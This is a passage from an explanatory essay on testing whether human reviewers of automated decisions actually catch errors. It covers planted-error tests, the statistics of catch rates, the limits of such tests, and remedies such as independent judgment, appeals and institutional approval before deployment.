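An inspector can plant errors to test a reviewer, because she can't count on a software fault like Allegheny County's to show which outputs were wrong. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, software that adds fictional but realistic threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS recommends it as a model. *Human review*, from the ICO, the British data-protection regulator, suggests a "mystery shopping" exercise that gives reviewers deliberately misleading information.

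A small test is enough to expose a figurehead. Suppose a reviewer misses all 30 planted errors. If she normally caught 10% of errors, the chance of missing 30 in a row would be

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%.

The inspector can be 95% confident that her catch rate is below about 10%. Reviewer B would usually catch at most two, while Reviewer A would catch about 18.

Thirty errors are too few to measure a competent reviewer's catch rate precisely. One who catches 18 could have a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 77%.

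The test also needs correct cases, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 30 errors. To show with the same confidence that her false-alarm rate is below 1%, she would have to accept about 300 correct cases without a mistake. With the planted errors, that makes about 330 cases, or 55 hours at ten minutes each. The inspector should also ask for her reasons. *Beyond Accuracy* counts a "right-reason hit" only if the overseer names what was wrong, so lucky guesses and general suspicion don't count.

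*EduPanel* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which experts checked an AI system that assesses teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct outputs, a d′ of about 1.1. At those rates, a reviewer of our 10,000 decisions would catch 220 errors and wrongly reverse 950 correct decisions, so the machine would do better alone. But the experts did this checking as part of a study, and they might object less readily if each objection changed somebody's result.

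Reviewers' own assessments of how well they are doing can't replace testing them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced defects without any visible failure. Participants were often highly confident when they missed these defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it.

### When the score misleads

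Planted errors are least realistic where real errors are rare. If a machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases, an inspector who plants 30 errors among 330 cases makes them about 90 times as common as usual. Because rare errors are easier to miss, the test will probably overstate how well the reviewer catches real ones. Spreading the planted errors over several months would help, but it would delay the result.

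The test is kept secret because reviewers who know about it are likely to take more care. An inspector can check whether they did by comparing the time they spent on test cases and ordinary ones. The test can't be secret from everyone, because somebody must remove each planted error before it affects a real person. Nobody should plant a false signal on a moving train, so train operators have to take the test in a simulator, where they know they are being tested.

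Another limit is that testers can plant only the errors they think of. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71. No system caught seven of the errors, and all seven were omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting something. People may also find omissions hard to notice, and the fault at Fort Totten was an omission.

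Records of real errors can fill some of these gaps. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects found after human review, how serious they were and how long they took to find. This avoids the use of artificial errors, but it misses defects that nobody discovers.

People sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. Two lending experts may both think a refusal was accurate but disagree about whether it was fair. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that a tester must choose a standard of fairness before counting the errors a reviewer catches. A reviewer who holds a different standard will appear to raise false alarms. The tester can still plant undisputed mistakes, such as another applicant's income in the file. For disputed cases, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the statistics.

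### What to do when a reviewer fails

A reviewer who can't recognize errors needs different help from one who recognizes them and keeps quiet, so an organization should find out which problem it has before spending money.

| Remedy | When it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More time or independent information | She can't tell wrong outputs from right ones | Wages and slower decisions |
| A right to stop without penalty | She notices errors but is afraid to act | More needless stops |
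| An appeal for the person affected | That person can recognize the error | Appeals staff, and effort for the victim |
| Public justification before deployment | Nobody has shown that review works | Tests and delay |
| An honest description of the post | She is really there to help people | Less reassurance and legal cover |

Giving reviewers ten minutes for each of the 10,000 decisions would cost $50,000 at $30 an hour. Reviewer A reduces the number of wrong decisions by 205, so each error avoided costs about $240. That is a low price for a cancer scan but a high one for a parking permit. Confidence scores would give reviewers more information, but Sterz and colleagues note that these, like training, have had inconsistent effects.

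The strongest recent evidence favors keeping the reviewer's judgment independent. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The paper uses more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets to compare this method with the usual one, where a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The independent method was more accurate in every dataset, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, and needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

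But the method did worse when the AI was wrong. In those cases, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people who disagreed with wrong advice stuck to their own judgment 80% of the time. The method still improved accuracy overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases and people who saw its advice often ignored it. An organization that wants a human mainly to catch the machine's worst mistakes might therefore choose differently from one that wants the most correct answers. Berger and colleagues combined judgments that people had already made, so the method still needs a trial in a real workplace.

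**Reviewers need a right to stop the system without penalty.** Where employers measure reviewers by the number of cases they handle, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends protecting the careers of those who override the machine. The EDPS gives the example of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. Performance targets favoured the number of debt notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed the notices without proper review. A ban on punishing overrides would have done little there unless the targets had changed too.

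Protection also won't help a reviewer who doesn't want to object. The EDPS describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending received recommendations from either a fair AI system or a biased one. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

**An appeal** gives some power to the person with the strongest reason to use it, who often has facts that the file lacks. It also takes less staff time than reviewing everything, because staff look only at contested cases. But few people appeal, as the 0.2% figure in the UnitedHealth lawsuit suggests, and nobody appeals against a mistake in their own favour. A child can't appeal when a hotline wrongly decides not to investigate a report about them.

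*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns against judging an appeal process by the number of appeals, since people may not appeal if they don't know about the process or fear reprisals. It recommends checking how accessible the process is, how long it takes, how often it changes the result and whether a different person re-examines the case. An inspector could also submit test appeals with known errors, as with any other reviewer.

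**Public justification.** Green proposes moving the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution, which he calls institutional oversight. A government agency would first have to write a report justifying its use of an algorithm for an important decision. If it plans to rely on human review, it must show that the review works, ideally by testing members of the public and then the staff who will do the job. The public or an elected body must approve the report before the agency can start. Green bases his proposal on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval, after a public meeting, to use surveillance technology.

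This rule places responsibility on the people who choose the system, and it makes it harder to appoint a reviewer without real authority because the agency must produce its evidence in advance. It would also stop some systems that no reviewer could fix. The EDPS likewise recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment. But Green offers no trial showing that agencies under such a rule make better decisions, and a council may approve a bad test as readily as a good one. Reviewers who do well before launch may become complacent a year later, so Green wants agencies to keep monitoring them.

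Sometimes the best remedy is to stop calling the person a safeguard. The ICO gives the example of an employer whose hiring manager weighs up the successful candidates but rejects others with a click because of a low automated score. It says such an employer can either involve a person meaningfully and consistently, or treat the decisions as automated and give candidates the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions.

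The ICO consulted on its guidance on automated decisions until May 29, 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. That November, the ICO still listed the guidance as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). In a draft impact assessment (2026), the ICO mentions evidence that organizations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

On the imaginary metro, this remedy costs little more than Ada's "Passenger Help" jacket. But if she used to be called a safety officer, that title may have protected her job, because a union can defend a safety post more easily than a service post. The company may have to promise to keep Ada on to get her to accept the new jacket.
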